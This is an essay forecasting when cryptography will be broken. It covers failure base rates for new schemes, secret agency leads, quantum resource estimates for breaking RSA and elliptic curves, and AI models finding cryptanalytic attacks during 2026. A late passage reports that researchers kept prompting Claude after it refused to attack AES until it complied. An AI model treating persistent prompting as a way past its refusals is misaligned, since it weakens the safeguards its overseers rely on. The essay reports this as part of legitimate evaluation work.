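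One core performs roughly 2^43 simple operations in an hour, so SIKE, Rainbow and the pairing curve each lost between 60 and 70 bits of security. At one bit every 18 months, cheaper computing would take 90 to 100 years to cause the same loss.

All four cases had a published warning, but that does not make warnings reliable predictors. Cryptographers have published attacks on weakened versions of AES for more than two decades, and the full cipher remains unbroken. Estimating how much a partial attack raises the chance of a break requires also counting the partial attacks that no break followed.

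### Counting the breaks

A forecaster who cannot tell which scheme will be broken next may still estimate how many will be. Bernstein tried this in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), using the 69 submissions that NIST accepted in 2017. He counted a submission as broken if known attacks put it below the required security level, even if those attacks were impractical to carry out. By 2023 researchers had broken 48% of the submissions, including 25% of the 48 that were still unbroken when the first round ended in January 2019 and 36% of the 28 that NIST selected for the second round.

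These percentages imply that 21 submissions fell in roughly the first 13 months and 12 more in the following four years. The failure rate was about 30% in the first year and about 7% a year among the survivors after that. New schemes fail most often when outsiders first examine them, so a rate measured on new designs is a poor guide to the rate for older ones.

Weak entries may inflate the 48% figure, since any team could enter and some designs lasted only days. They are less of a problem for the 25% figure, which leaves out everything broken in the first round, and even less for the 36% figure, which covers entries that NIST's own experts had picked. The higher rate among selected entries doesn't show that NIST chose badly, since analysts concentrate on the designs most likely to become standards. Bernstein also warned that the true failure rates could be much higher, because his count includes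 only the attacks that someone had found and published.

For older schemes, a simple starting point is Laplace's rule of succession. If all a forecaster knows is that a scheme has survived m years, the rule puts its chance of surviving n more at

(m + 1) / (m + n + 1).

In the summer of 2022, SIDH was 11 years old, so the rule gave it a 12/22 chance of lasting another decade and a 45% chance of being broken. RSA is 49 years old in 2026, so the rule gives it a 17% chance of being broken within ten years. The rule does poorly in a rough test against NIST's competition. It predicts that half of all new schemes will be broken in their first year and two-thirds of the survivors in the next four, but the actual figures were 30% and 25%. One reason may be that most submissions reused ideas that cryptographers had already studied for years.

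The rule also measures a scheme's age when it should measure the effort spent attacking it. Beullens notes that attacks on Rainbow had seemed to stabilize after 2008, until its entry in the competition gave people a reason to look again. Much of that decade therefore added little evidence that Rainbow was secure. Effort can also change suddenly for much older schemes. McEliece, the oldest post-quantum encryption scheme, had survived for nearly 50 years when researchers published an AI-assisted attack in August 2026.

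A base rate can still help with planning. An organization that depends on ten young schemes should expect to replace some of them and design its systems to allow this. If two schemes each have a 25% chance of failing and their failures are independent, a hybrid of the two has about a 6% chance of failing. Independence is a strong assumption, though. The attack on SIKE broke all its security levels at once, so combining two schemes that rely on the same mathematics offers much less protection than this calculation suggests.

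### How far secret knowledge ran ahead

These counts include only published breaks. Intelligence agencies that discover that an algorithm is broken have tended to keep it secret, as AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) points out. A few old secrets have since become public, so it is possible to compare what insiders knew with what the public knew at the time.

The best-known case of secret knowledge is the invention of public-key cryptography at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. James Ellis worked out in 1970 that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973 that was essentially RSA, and Malcolm Williamson found the equivalent of Diffie and Hellman's key exchange in 1974. Diffie and Hellman published theirs in 1976, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman described RSA in 1977. GCHQ was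 therefore two to six years ahead, depending on the idea, but it kept the work secret until 1997.

With DES, the insiders' lead was longer, about 16 years. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis in 1990. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference passes through the cipher, because some outcomes are more likely than others and reveal parts of the key. (Wang's attack on MD5 applied a similar idea to a hash function.) DES turned out to be surprisingly resistant. In 1994 Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, explained that its designers had known of the technique by 1974, had chosen the cipher's substitution tables to withstand it, and had kept it secret after discussions with the NSA.

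In the 1970s, outsiders suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in those tables. According to an internal NSA history, the agency instead helped IBM strengthen them but pressed for a 48-bit key, and the two sides settled on 56 bits. Bernstein (2022), in *NSA's influence on cryptographic standards*, credits the history's release to requests by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, and by the website Cryptome. Parts of the history are still classified. The critics were wrong about the tables, but they could check the key length with arithmetic and were right about it.

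The Flame malware shows that a secret method does not always let attackers do more than public methods would. Researchers who analyzed Flame in 2012 found that its makers had forged a Microsoft certificate with a chosen-prefix collision in MD5. Marc Stevens established that they had used an unpublished variant of the attack. Flame's certificate dates from 2010, but Stevens and two colleagues had already produced chosen-prefix collisions in 2007, and a larger team had used one to forge a certificate in 2008. Flame's makers had evidently employed skilled cryptanalysts, but the certificate does not prove that they were ahead of the public.

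| Knowledge | Known in secret | Published | Lead | Secret revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | 1997 |
| An RSA-like scheme | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years | 1997 |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years | 1994 |
| MD5 chosen-prefix collisions | by 2010 | 2007 | none shown | 2012 |

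Averaging these leads would be a mistake. Agencies choose what to release, and they have more reason to reveal an invention that reflects well on them than an attack they still use. Also, a lead can be measured only after the public has caught up, so the longest ones may be missing from the table.

Secret teams' leads over public researchers may have become shorter since the 1970s, when few people outside government studied cryptography. AI Frontiers notes that the field's main online archive received about 2,300 papers in 2025, which suggests a few thousand active researchers. Independent groups now often reach the same idea at nearly the same time. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* presents a second attack on SIKE, found independently of Castryck and Decru's, although one of its inventors had worked with them on a related project. Two groups also found quasi-polynomial algorithms for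 discrete logarithms using different methods. When several public teams are that close to a discovery, a secret team could easily make it first, but it probably won't be the only one to know for 16 years. This is less reassuring for specialized schemes that only a handful of outsiders study.

### The public record as a lower bound

The public record is only a lower bound on attackers' abilities. A published attack proves that at least one group can carry it out, but other groups may have attacks they keep secret. Forecasting the next public result is therefore different from forecasting when anyone will first succeed. The public factoring record can show that a forecaster expected too little progress, as it did with Rivest's 1990 estimate of key lengths. It is weaker evidence that a forecaster expected too much, because someone may have made the predicted progress in secret.

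Taken too far, this argument would make every forecast of danger impossible to refute. Anyone could claim that an agency broke 2048-bit RSA years ago, and no public record could prove them wrong. The disclosed cases set some limits on such claims, since they include several leads of a few years but only one of 16 years, from a time when the public field barely existed. A secret attack also does no harm until someone uses it, and using it can expose it, as happened with Flame.

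A planner can allow for secrecy by adding a term to Mosca's rule. Suppose z is the number of years until someone publicly demonstrates a break and s is the lead of the best secret attacker. The organization then has a problem if

x + y > z − s.

The hospital in the earlier example could narrowly avoid a loss by finishing its migration in 2031. But if an agency has a code-breaking machine in 2044, two years before the public one, it could read records that the hospital encrypts between 2029 and 2031 while they are still within their 15 years.

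## When will a quantum computer break RSA?

SIKE fell to a method that nobody had expected, and one ordinary processor core was enough to run it. The mathematician Peter Shor published the quantum attack on RSA in 1994, but attackers still lack a quantum computer large enough to run it. A forecaster has to estimate how large that machine must be and how soon someone will build it. The estimated size has fallen roughly a thousandfold since 2019, at least on paper, while many of the dates predicted for the machine have slipped.

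### Shor's algorithm

Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding a period. When successive powers of 5 are divided by 33, the remainders are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, and then the sequence repeats. The period is 10. Halfway through it the remainder is 23, and 23² leaves a remainder of 1. So 33 divides 23² − 1², which equals 22 × 24. As in the quadratic sieve, each of these numbers shares a factor with 33, here 11 and 3. (Some starting numbers have no useful halfway value, and then another has to be tried.)

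For a 2048-bit number, the period is usually hundreds of digits long, so no ordinary computer could list the remainders until they repeat. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition. Eleven qubits can hold a superposition of all the exponents from 0 to 2,047, and one pass through the circuit computes the remainder for each. Reading out the remainders at this point would give only one of them, at random, which wouldn't reveal the period.

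Shor solved this by applying an operation called the quantum Fourier transform to the exponents before reading them. It makes most readings cancel out, leaving those near multiples of 2,048 divided by the period. For a period of 10, these are 0, 204.8, 409.6, 614.4 and so on. If the machine reads 614, dividing by 2,048 gives 0.2998. The closest fraction with a denominator below 33 is 3/10, and its denominator is the period. An unlucky reading such as 410 gives 1/5 instead, and the machine has to run again.

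A variant of the method finds discrete logarithms, so it also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography. The mathematics is not in dispute. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents wrote out the attacks on 2048-bit RSA and on a standard elliptic curve in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

### Physical and logical qubits

The difficulty is noise, because today's good qubits make an error about once in a thousand operations and Shor's algorithm needs billions of operations in a row without one. According to *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026), a machine without error correction can manage only thousands of operations.

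Engineers therefore plan to spread each unit of information over many physical qubits, which together form one logical qubit. In the most studied scheme, the surface code, the physical qubits sit on a square grid, and the machine constantly measures groups of neighbors to locate errors without disturbing the stored information. If physical errors are rarer than a certain threshold, enlarging the grid makes logical errors exponentially rarer. Google demonstrated this in December 2024 with its 105-qubit Willow chip. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) describes this as the chip's main significance, since many had feared that extra qubits would add errors faster than correction could remove them.

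Error correction has a large overhead. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, calculated it for a machine that corrects errors a million times a second. One run takes 12 hours and uses fewer than 1,600 logical qubits, which gives about 7 × 10^13 opportunities for a logical error. For a 93% chance that none occurs, the probability of an error at each opportunity must be at most 1 in 10^15. An active logical qubit then needs 1,352 physical qubits, and an idle one, which can be packed more densely, needs 430. The design has 131 active and 1,280 idle logical qubits plus a work area of 170,352 physical qubits, for a total of 897,864 physical qubits. Factoring one key takes about nine runs, or five days.

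### Why factoring 15 says so little

Experimenters used Shor's algorithm to factor 15 in 2001 and 21 in 2012. A skeptic might extrapolate from those two results that RSA will be safe for centuries.

But these experiments left out most of what makes the problem hard. When powers of any suitable number are divided by 15, the remainders repeat after two or four steps, so the period is easy to find. The experimenters also used what they already knew about the answer to simplify their circuits, which were short enough to run without error correction. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that even factoring a 128-bit number would be a toy problem, because some of the algorithm's building blocks become irrelevant at that size.

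A quantum computer's work also grows much more slowly with key size than the number field sieve's. By Gidney's figures, going from a 1024-bit to a 2048-bit key raises the number of logical qubits from 742 to 1,399 and the number of Toffoli gates from 1.1 billion to 6.5 billion. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. These gates take up most of the running time, so researchers count them to measure the work. Doubling the key size from 1024 bits therefore multiplies the quantum computer's work by about six and the sieve's by about a billion. An 8192-bit key would need only about 40 times as many gates as a 2048-bit one.

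Quantum factoring records could stay tiny for decades and then jump quickly to the key sizes people use. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) argues that progress comes in steps, as engineers get error rates below the threshold for error correction or learn to link separate modules. If a team solves all its scaling problems before it can break a 32-bit elliptic-curve key, it may need little more time to break a 256-bit one.

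A better milestone would require every part of the full attack. Pappalardo and colleagues propose solving a discrete logarithm problem with a 512-bit prime, which ordinary computers can already do. On their design, this would take 21 minutes and 6,656 physical qubits, under a third of the number needed for 2048-bit RSA.

### From 20 million qubits to under 100,000

In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that a machine with 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2048-bit RSA number in eight hours. They assumed a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbors, one error per thousand gates, an error-correction cycle of one microsecond, and control electronics that react in ten microseconds. In May 2025 Gidney kept all these assumptions and lowered the estimate to fewer than one million qubits, with a running time of less than a week.

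Much of the saving came from a 2024 idea by Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher. They showed that a quantum computer can work with remainders after division by thousands of small primes, and add up only the leading digits of the final result. It therefore needs fewer than the 2,048 logical qubits that researchers had widely assumed were necessary for arithmetic on 2048-bit numbers. Their version needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, which Gidney reduced to 6.5 billion. He also stored idle qubits more densely and found room for savings in the part of the machine that prepares the special states Toffoli gates consume.

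The gain is smaller if running time counts too. Twenty million qubits running for eight hours come to 6.7 million qubit-days, and Gidney's newer design uses about 4.5 million. His design needs far fewer qubits mainly because it runs for longer. That reduction still matters to a forecaster because the size of the machine is the main obstacle.

Gidney wrote that he saw no way to reduce the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing his physical assumptions. Nine months later, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) lowered the estimate to below 100,000 by assuming connections between qubits that are not neighbors. The team, at Iceberg Quantum in Sydney, kept Gidney's error rate and timings but replaced the surface code with codes that need these connections and pack many logical qubits into one block. The computation would take about a month and use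 roughly 3 million qubit-days.

Babbush and colleagues, a Google-led team that includes Gidney, doubt that this machine would be easier to build. Each qubit would need ten connections, which do not fit on a flat chip. They add that nobody has simulated the codes extensively or found an efficient way to decode their error signals. The advantage also depends on fast hardware. Webster and colleagues estimate that a machine with a one-millisecond correction cycle and the same error rate would need 9.5 million qubits to finish in a month. Gidney's statement has held up so far because it was about his own assumptions.

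Later estimates in 2026 were lower still because they were based on other kinds of hardware. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, designed a machine that uses lasers to move single atoms so that any two can be brought together. About 102,000 atoms could factor a 2048-bit number in 97 days. Designs with 11,000 to 14,000 atoms would also work in principle, but they would take years. The researchers, most of whom work at the company Oratomic, assume that each error-correction cycle takes one millisecond, but recent experiments needed several.

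The smallest practical-looking figure for RSA comes from Pappalardo and colleagues at the French company Alice & Bob, who in October 2026 estimated that breaking it would take 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days. The company builds cat qubits, superconducting circuits that rarely flip between 0 and 1 by accident, so the machine mainly has to correct a second type of error. The estimate assumes practically no accidental flips, which means that a single qubit would have to hold its value for about a hundred years, far longer than anyone has measured. If qubits hold their values for only an hour, the number of qubits needed doubles to about 45,000.

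| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 2048-bit RSA | 20 million | 8 hours | flat grid, 0.1% errors |
| Gidney, 2025 | 2048-bit RSA | under 1 million | under a week | the same |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | 2048-bit RSA | under 100,000 | about a month | ten connections per qubit |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 2048-bit RSA | about 102,000 | 97 days | movable atoms |
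| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 2048-bit RSA | 22,593 | 3.14 days | cat qubits, almost no flips |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | about 20 minutes | flat grid, 0.1% errors |

Only the first two rows and the last share the same hardware assumptions, so the changes in qubit count down the table reflect more demanding machines as well as better algorithms. The companies behind the lowest figures sell or design the hardware they assume, but their calculations are public and others can check them.

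The algorithm itself is still improving. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) redesigns Gidney's circuit using a search guided by a large language model. Much of the saving comes from looking up values for as many as 24 small primes at once instead of one at a time. One version needs 978 million Toffoli gates and 2,433 logical qubits, which is far fewer gates than Gidney's circuit but about 70% more logical qubits. The paper counts logical qubits and gates, which cannot be compared directly with the physical counts in the table.

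Such a circuit is hard to check because its compressed registers overflow about once in 10^10 cases, too rarely for random tests to catch. Li and colleagues therefore had to prove a limit on the overflows mathematically.

### Elliptic curves would probably fall first

On ordinary computers, a 256-bit elliptic-curve key is about as hard to break as a 3072-bit RSA key. Elliptic curves became popular because their keys are short, but this also makes them easier to break with Shor's algorithm, whose qubit and gate counts depend mainly on the length of the numbers. Babbush and colleagues estimate that 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates are enough to break the curve that Bitcoin uses. Gidney's circuit for RSA needs about 70 times as many gates.

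With Gidney's hardware assumptions, the attack would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and 18 to 23 minutes. The best earlier estimate was about 9 million qubits. An attacker could do half of the computation before seeing the public key, which would shorten the wait to 9 to 12 minutes. Bitcoin records a new block of transactions about every ten minutes, so a thief could sometimes work out a key and redirect a payment before it is recorded. Under ideal conditions for the thief, this would succeed about 41% of the time.

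Companies working with other hardware have estimated that smaller machines could do the same task. IonQ, which builds quantum computers from electrically charged atoms, estimates that it would take 20,000 qubits and just under 26 days. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate about 30,000 cat qubits and an hour, though they worked out this case in less detail than RSA.

Most forecasts use 2048-bit RSA as their benchmark. But elliptic curves protect much of today's web traffic, messaging and software updates. If quantum computers break those first, even a correct forecast for RSA could give a date that is too late for many users.

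Babbush and colleagues also withheld their circuits. To support their numbers, they published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing why. The proof shows that they have a circuit of the stated size that gave correct results on 9,000 random inputs. They believe researchers should now stop publishing the details of improved quantum attacks. If others agree, someone may privately know of a better attack than the best public estimate reflects, just as someone may have broken ciphers that the public record doesn't list as broken.

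### Extrapolating the hardware

Gershteyn and Alber (2026) report in *Quantum Horizon* that the largest machines of 2026 have between 1,000 and 1,200 physical qubits, and the best demonstrations of logical qubits have reached 96. Forecasters have tried to extrapolate from such figures, much as others extrapolated from factoring records.

In 2020, Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel made one of the earlier forecasts, judging that a quantum computer was unlikely to factor 2048-bit RSA before 2039, according to Mejia, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) in *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator*. Nobody can score that forecast until 2039 unless such a machine arrives earlier. When they made it, the best published estimate of the qubits required was still 20 million.

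Mejia and colleagues, most of them at MIT, built a calculator that exponentially extrapolates the number of physical qubits each manufacturer plans to build. It divides that number by the physical qubits needed per logical qubit, then finds the year in which there are enough logical qubits to break the encryption. For 2048-bit RSA, it gives 2034 using IBM's plan, 2033 using IonQ's, and 2028 using the plan from QuEra, which builds neutral-atom computers.

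The authors consider the companies' plans too optimistic, QuEra's in particular, but their own assumption about error correction is also generous. They start IBM at 264 physical qubits per logical qubit and let the ratio improve by 23% a year, reaching a few dozen by 2034. Gidney's design needs between 430 and 1,352 physical qubits per logical qubit. Better codes may close that gap, but the authors' calculator is built on the assumption that they will. Hardware speed barely affects the dates, because Shor's algorithm has such a large advantage that a machine big enough to run it beats ordinary computers at once.

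In June 2026, Gershteyn and Alber combined several kinds of evidence in a model where the largest machine doubles in size every 1 to 2.5 years, the number of qubits needed to break RSA halves every 4 to 20 years, and builders need another 2 to 12 years to turn enough raw qubits into a working error-corrected computer. By a rough calculation, getting from 1,200 qubits to 500,000 takes almost nine doublings, or 9 to 22 years, and the extra delay puts the date between 2037 and 2060. Their full simulation, which also includes much higher estimates of the qubits needed, centers near 2052.

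Expert surveys center near 2038 to 2040. Gershteyn and Alber chose to give the surveys and the engineering model equal weight, and estimated about a one-in-six chance of a code-breaking quantum computer by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The combined forecast has two peaks, and its median, 2046, falls in the unlikely years between them. The 2035 estimate depends on this weighting. It is about 8% if the surveys get a quarter of the weight and about 24% if they get three quarters.

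The model may also underestimate how quickly the qubit requirement will fall. Between 2019 and 2025, the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA fell from 20 million to one million under the same hardware assumptions, halving about every 17 months. The fastest rate in the model is a halving every four years. But Gidney saw no room for another tenfold cut under those assumptions, so extending the recent rate for decades would be at least as risky as using the model's slower one.

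Other modelers expect the machine much sooner. In *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum*, Grover, Haile and colleagues (2026) find that the risk to RSA passes 50% between 2030 and 2032. These early dates depend on their assumption that AI will speed up both the hardware and the software, and nobody has measured the size of that speed-up. They present the result as a stress test. All of them disclose ties to EnQuanta, which sells encryption products designed to resist quantum computers, though this doesn't make the model wrong.

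### Surveys and odds

In an often-quoted 2015 forecast, Michele Mosca, who devised the rule for when to migrate, gave a one in seven chance that a quantum computer would break widely used public-key cryptography by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031.

By December 2026 nobody had publicly broken RSA with a quantum computer. This is consistent with Mosca's first forecast, which put the chance of a break at one in seven, but it is only weak evidence that he forecast well. Someone who had put the chance at 1% would have expected the same outcome with slightly more confidence, and a single decade without a break hardly distinguishes the two forecasts. The Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the result. Mosca's forecast scores 0.02, where 0 is perfect and a forecast that a break was certain would have scored 1.

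His second forecast will be a harder test. Given that no break had happened by 2026, the original odds imply a chance of

(1/2 − 1/7) / (1 − 1/7) = 5/12,

or about 42%, for the five years to 2031. Gershteyn and Alber give about 17% for a period four years longer. If 2031 passes without a break, Mosca's odds will look too high, though even then a single miss at 50% would prove little.

Since then the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body for the financial industry, has regularly surveyed quantum computing experts. Mothukuri and Parizi report that experts in the 2024 survey put the chance of a code-breaking machine by 2034 at 34% on average, up from 17% in the 2022 survey. Mothukuri and Parizi attribute the rise to progress in error correction, revised company plans and falling estimates of the number of qubits needed.

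Such a jump does not necessarily mean that experts have changed their minds. The panel can change from year to year, and if the experts choose ranges instead of exact numbers, the average depends on where in each range the analyst places the answer. The chance of a machine "within ten years" should also rise over time even if every expert's forecast stays the same, because each year's window ends a year later. A rise in the figure for a fixed year, such as 2034, is better evidence that experts expect the machine sooner.

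Mothukuri and Parizi stress that the estimates have risen in every survey, which they take as a sign that the threat is accelerating. It could also mean that the experts react too slowly, since someone who expects to raise an estimate next year should raise it now. There are too few surveys to decide between these explanations, and the experts' forecasts can't be scored before 2034.

Reviews often reduce these forecasts to one phrase. *Are Enterprises Ready for Quantum-Safe Cybersecurity?* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes an expert consensus that such machines will arrive in the 2030s. The experts' average estimate of a 34% chance by 2034 is compatible with that, but it also means that, on average, they thought it about twice as likely that no such machine would exist by then.

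### Predictions that have come due

Companies and executives usually give dates without probabilities, which makes their predictions easier to score. Several well-known ones have come due.

| Made | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | D-Wave would have a 1,024-qubit machine in 2008 | the company passed 1,000 qubits in 2015 |
| 2017 | Google's team would beat ordinary supercomputers at some task that year | Google announced this in October 2019 |
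| 2018 | quantum computers could break current encryption in little more than five years (Arvind Krishna, then head of IBM Research) | no public break by December 2026 |
| 2020 | IBM would build a 1,121-qubit chip in 2023 | IBM presented it in December 2023 |
| 2025 | QuEra's plan implied an advantage in search in 2025 and in factoring in 2026 (Mejia and colleagues) | no public demonstration of either |

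D-Wave's date was about seven years too early, and Google's was about two. D-Wave's type of machine also cannot run Shor's algorithm, so it would not have threatened RSA even if delivered on time. Krishna's warning used the word "could", so strictly speaking nothing has refuted it. Anyone who took it as a firm forecast of a break by the end of 2023 was wrong by at least three years. The last row was calculated from a company's plan by researchers who had already said they did not trust the plan.

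IBM hit its target on time, but the target was a number of physical qubits on a chip, which a company can largely control by deciding what to build. The chip's 1,121 qubits had no error correction on the scale that Shor's algorithm requires, so IBM's success was little help in predicting when a quantum computer would break RSA.

How late a prediction can come true and still deserve credit is partly a matter of taste. In *Has quantum cryptanalysis actually achieved anything?*, a February post to a cryptography mailing list, Garret (2025) defended an old forecast that a machine would be world chess champion within ten years, although by his reckoning it was about 40 years off. Jon Callas replied that by this standard every failed doomsday prophecy might count as a success. Garret, a former AI researcher, admitted that he had left the field because he expected no significant progress in his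 lifetime, and that it took about 20 years to prove him badly wrong. He had also been pessimistic about quantum code-breaking, but steady progress had made him unsure.

For cryptography, the direction of the error matters more than the label. Except for the one about IBM's chip, which arrived on time, the predictions in the table expected too much too soon. Such errors waste users' money and attention. A long run of them can also make people discount the next warning, which would be a worse mistake.

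### Why dates slip while requirements fall

In 2019 the best quantum computers had about 50 working qubits, and the attack on RSA needed 20 million, a gap of about 400,000 to one. By 2026 the machines had roughly twenty times as many qubits, and theorists had cut the requirement, on the same assumptions, by a factor of twenty. Hardware and theory therefore contributed about equally to narrowing the gap, which is now a little under a thousand to one and still too wide for anyone to attack a real key.

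A better algorithm is available to everyone on the day it is published. Hardware takes longer because all its parts have to work together. Experimenters have trapped more than 6,000 atoms in one array but, as Cain and colleagues note, have not yet computed with that many. Demonstrations of error-corrected computing with atoms have used up to about 500. A new design may also need fewer qubits only because it requires better ones, more connections or months of uninterrupted running, so the qubit count alone understates the difficulty of building it. Companies that need investors also have a reason to announce early dates.

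The qubit estimates have the same weakness as Rivest's estimate of 40 quadrillion years, since the next paper may describe a more efficient attack. A planner who decided in 2019 to watch for a 20-million-qubit machine would have been looking for one at least 20 times too large.

Gidney supports NIST's dates of 2030 and 2035, although he does not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, because "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow". His argument holds as long as there is a real chance that progress will be faster than expected. Researchers have already underestimated their own field once, when they assumed that RSA could not be attacked with fewer logical qubits than the key has bits.

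In Gershteyn and Alber's combined forecast, the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer by the end of 2045 is a little under one half. An agency that relies on RSA until 2035 to protect secrets that must be kept for ten years faces that risk. Halving the figure, because predicted dates for quantum computers have so often slipped, still leaves a risk of more than 20%.

The results on lattice problems announced in November 2026 are a reminder that the replacement schemes also rest on assumptions. But hybrid schemes guard against a weak replacement better than delaying the transition does. Le and colleagues report that fewer than 5% of enterprises have a formal plan for it.

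Waiting for a clear signal is risky, because there may not be one. Babbush and colleagues expect laboratories to become more secretive as they approach a working machine, and think the first sign could conceivably be stolen cryptocurrency. In their view, by the time someone publicly demonstrates Shor's algorithm on a 32-bit elliptic curve, the migration may already be too late.

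## AI systems that find attacks, 2026

Until recently, people found the attacks on ciphers and used computers only to carry them out. During 2026 AI models began to find attacks themselves, using ordinary computers rather than the quantum hardware that most forecasters were watching. A benchmark measured this ability in July. By early December the US government was urging the operators of its most sensitive networks to replace their public-key cryptography faster, because AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in widely used schemes.

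### What the benchmark measured

Cryptanalysis is easier to test than many skills, because a program can check whether a practical attack works. CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks for language models, takes advantage of this. Most of the tasks come from four competitions that NIST held to choose new standards, and they cover six families of schemes, including block ciphers and hash functions. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, reprinted the abstract, which divides the tasks into three tiers:

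- Tier 1 contains schemes with known practical attacks.
- Tier 2 contains schemes without one. Models attack them at full strength and in scaled-down versions.
- Tier 3 contains schemes in actual use, at the limit of what cryptanalysts can attack.

The five models tested were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5; OpenAI's GPT-5.5; and GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download. Depending on the model, they broke 65% to 86% of the Tier 1 schemes, 6 to 12 of the Tier 2 schemes at full strength, and 24 to 61 of the scaled-down versions.

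The Tier 1 scores are the weakest evidence of ability because the attacks were already published, so the models may have learned them in training. Memorization explains the Tier 2 results less well. The models also found problems that, as far as the researchers know, were new. One was a design flaw that lets an attacker recover the key in SpoC, a cipher that also detects tampering. Another was an error in the published security proof of KINDI, a post-quantum encryption scheme. The error removes a reason to trust KINDI but is not itself an attack.

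### The price of finding an attack

Anthropic also tested Claude Mythos Preview, which found new attacks on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was evaluating, and on AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Neither attack put anyone's data at risk, because HAWK was still a candidate and cryptographers had known other attacks on seven rounds of AES for years, so the safety margin was still three rounds.

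Each result cost about $100,000, according to a reader who summarized Anthropic's account in a comment on Schneier's post. The computing for the first SHA-1 collision cost about the same, but it only ran a method that cryptographers had spent 12 years improving, whereas Anthropic paid to find the method. Cost estimates like Walker's for SHA-1 assume a fixed number of steps, because nobody could say what it would cost to find an attack with fewer. Now that AI models can do the searching, a forecaster can begin to ask how many bits of security a million dollars of searching removes. Two successes are too few to answer that, especially without a count of the searches that failed.

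Finding an attack can also be much cheaper than running it. The same reader quoted a footnote in which Anthropic estimated that running an attack would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

By the reader's account, Claude at first refused to attack AES, and the researchers kept prompting it. After a last message of encouragement, it worked for three days and produced a billion tokens (short pieces of text) before finding the attack in the paper. For HAWK, several copies of Claude searched the literature and worked in parallel, and the successful idea came from an exchange between them. A test that ended with the first refusals would have shown no ability to attack AES. Test results are therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, just as the public factoring record is a lower bound on what attackers can factor.

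### From August to November

In August cryptographers published an attack on McEliece, which protects messages with error-correcting codes, and acknowledged that AI had helped with their proof. AI Frontiers reports that preliminary estimates put the computation needed to find a key below the security level NIST had set. That counts as a break, though the attack may still take more computation than anyone can carry out. McEliece was 48 years old, so Laplace's rule would have put its chance of being broken within a year at only about 2%.

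In October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver gets a list of conditions, each with three true-or-false variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and must decide whether any choice of values satisfies them all. According to the hypothesis, the work for the hardest lists grows as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed number above zero. The work for OpenAI's algorithm grows more slowly, and the algorithm came with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

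The result need not make ciphers easier to break. Anyone can write the search for a key as a 3-SAT puzzle, but the puzzle needs a variable for nearly every logic operation in the cipher, not only for each bit of the key. Testing one AES-128 key takes roughly 2^15, or 33,000, such operations. Suppose, for illustration, that an algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(n/log n) steps, with the logarithm in base 2. With n = 2^15, the exponent is 32,768/15, or about 2,200, so solving the puzzle would take about 2^2200 steps, while trying every key takes only 2^128. The hypothesis also concerned the hardest puzzles, whereas a cipher's security depends on typical keys being hard to find.

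The refutation did have one theoretical consequence for cryptography. Researchers have used OpenAI's result to attack structured lattices, the basis of the main post-quantum standards, on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of 21 experts, mentions this in a footnote to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

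In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit RSA keys. This method is closer to practical use, but even if it made factoring 2048-bit keys a thousand times cheaper, each one would still cost tens of trillions of dollars.

### The lattice papers

On November 16 Anthropic showed several members of the review group new results on lattices. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that rumors spread over the next two weeks. Some people claimed on social media that an AI had broken RSA. (Eric Lu did factor RSA-270 that month, but that number has fewer than half as many digits as a 2048-bit key.) Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a result, called it "very significant" but said that it did not concern RSA. Another rumor was that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, the question of whether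 every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve.

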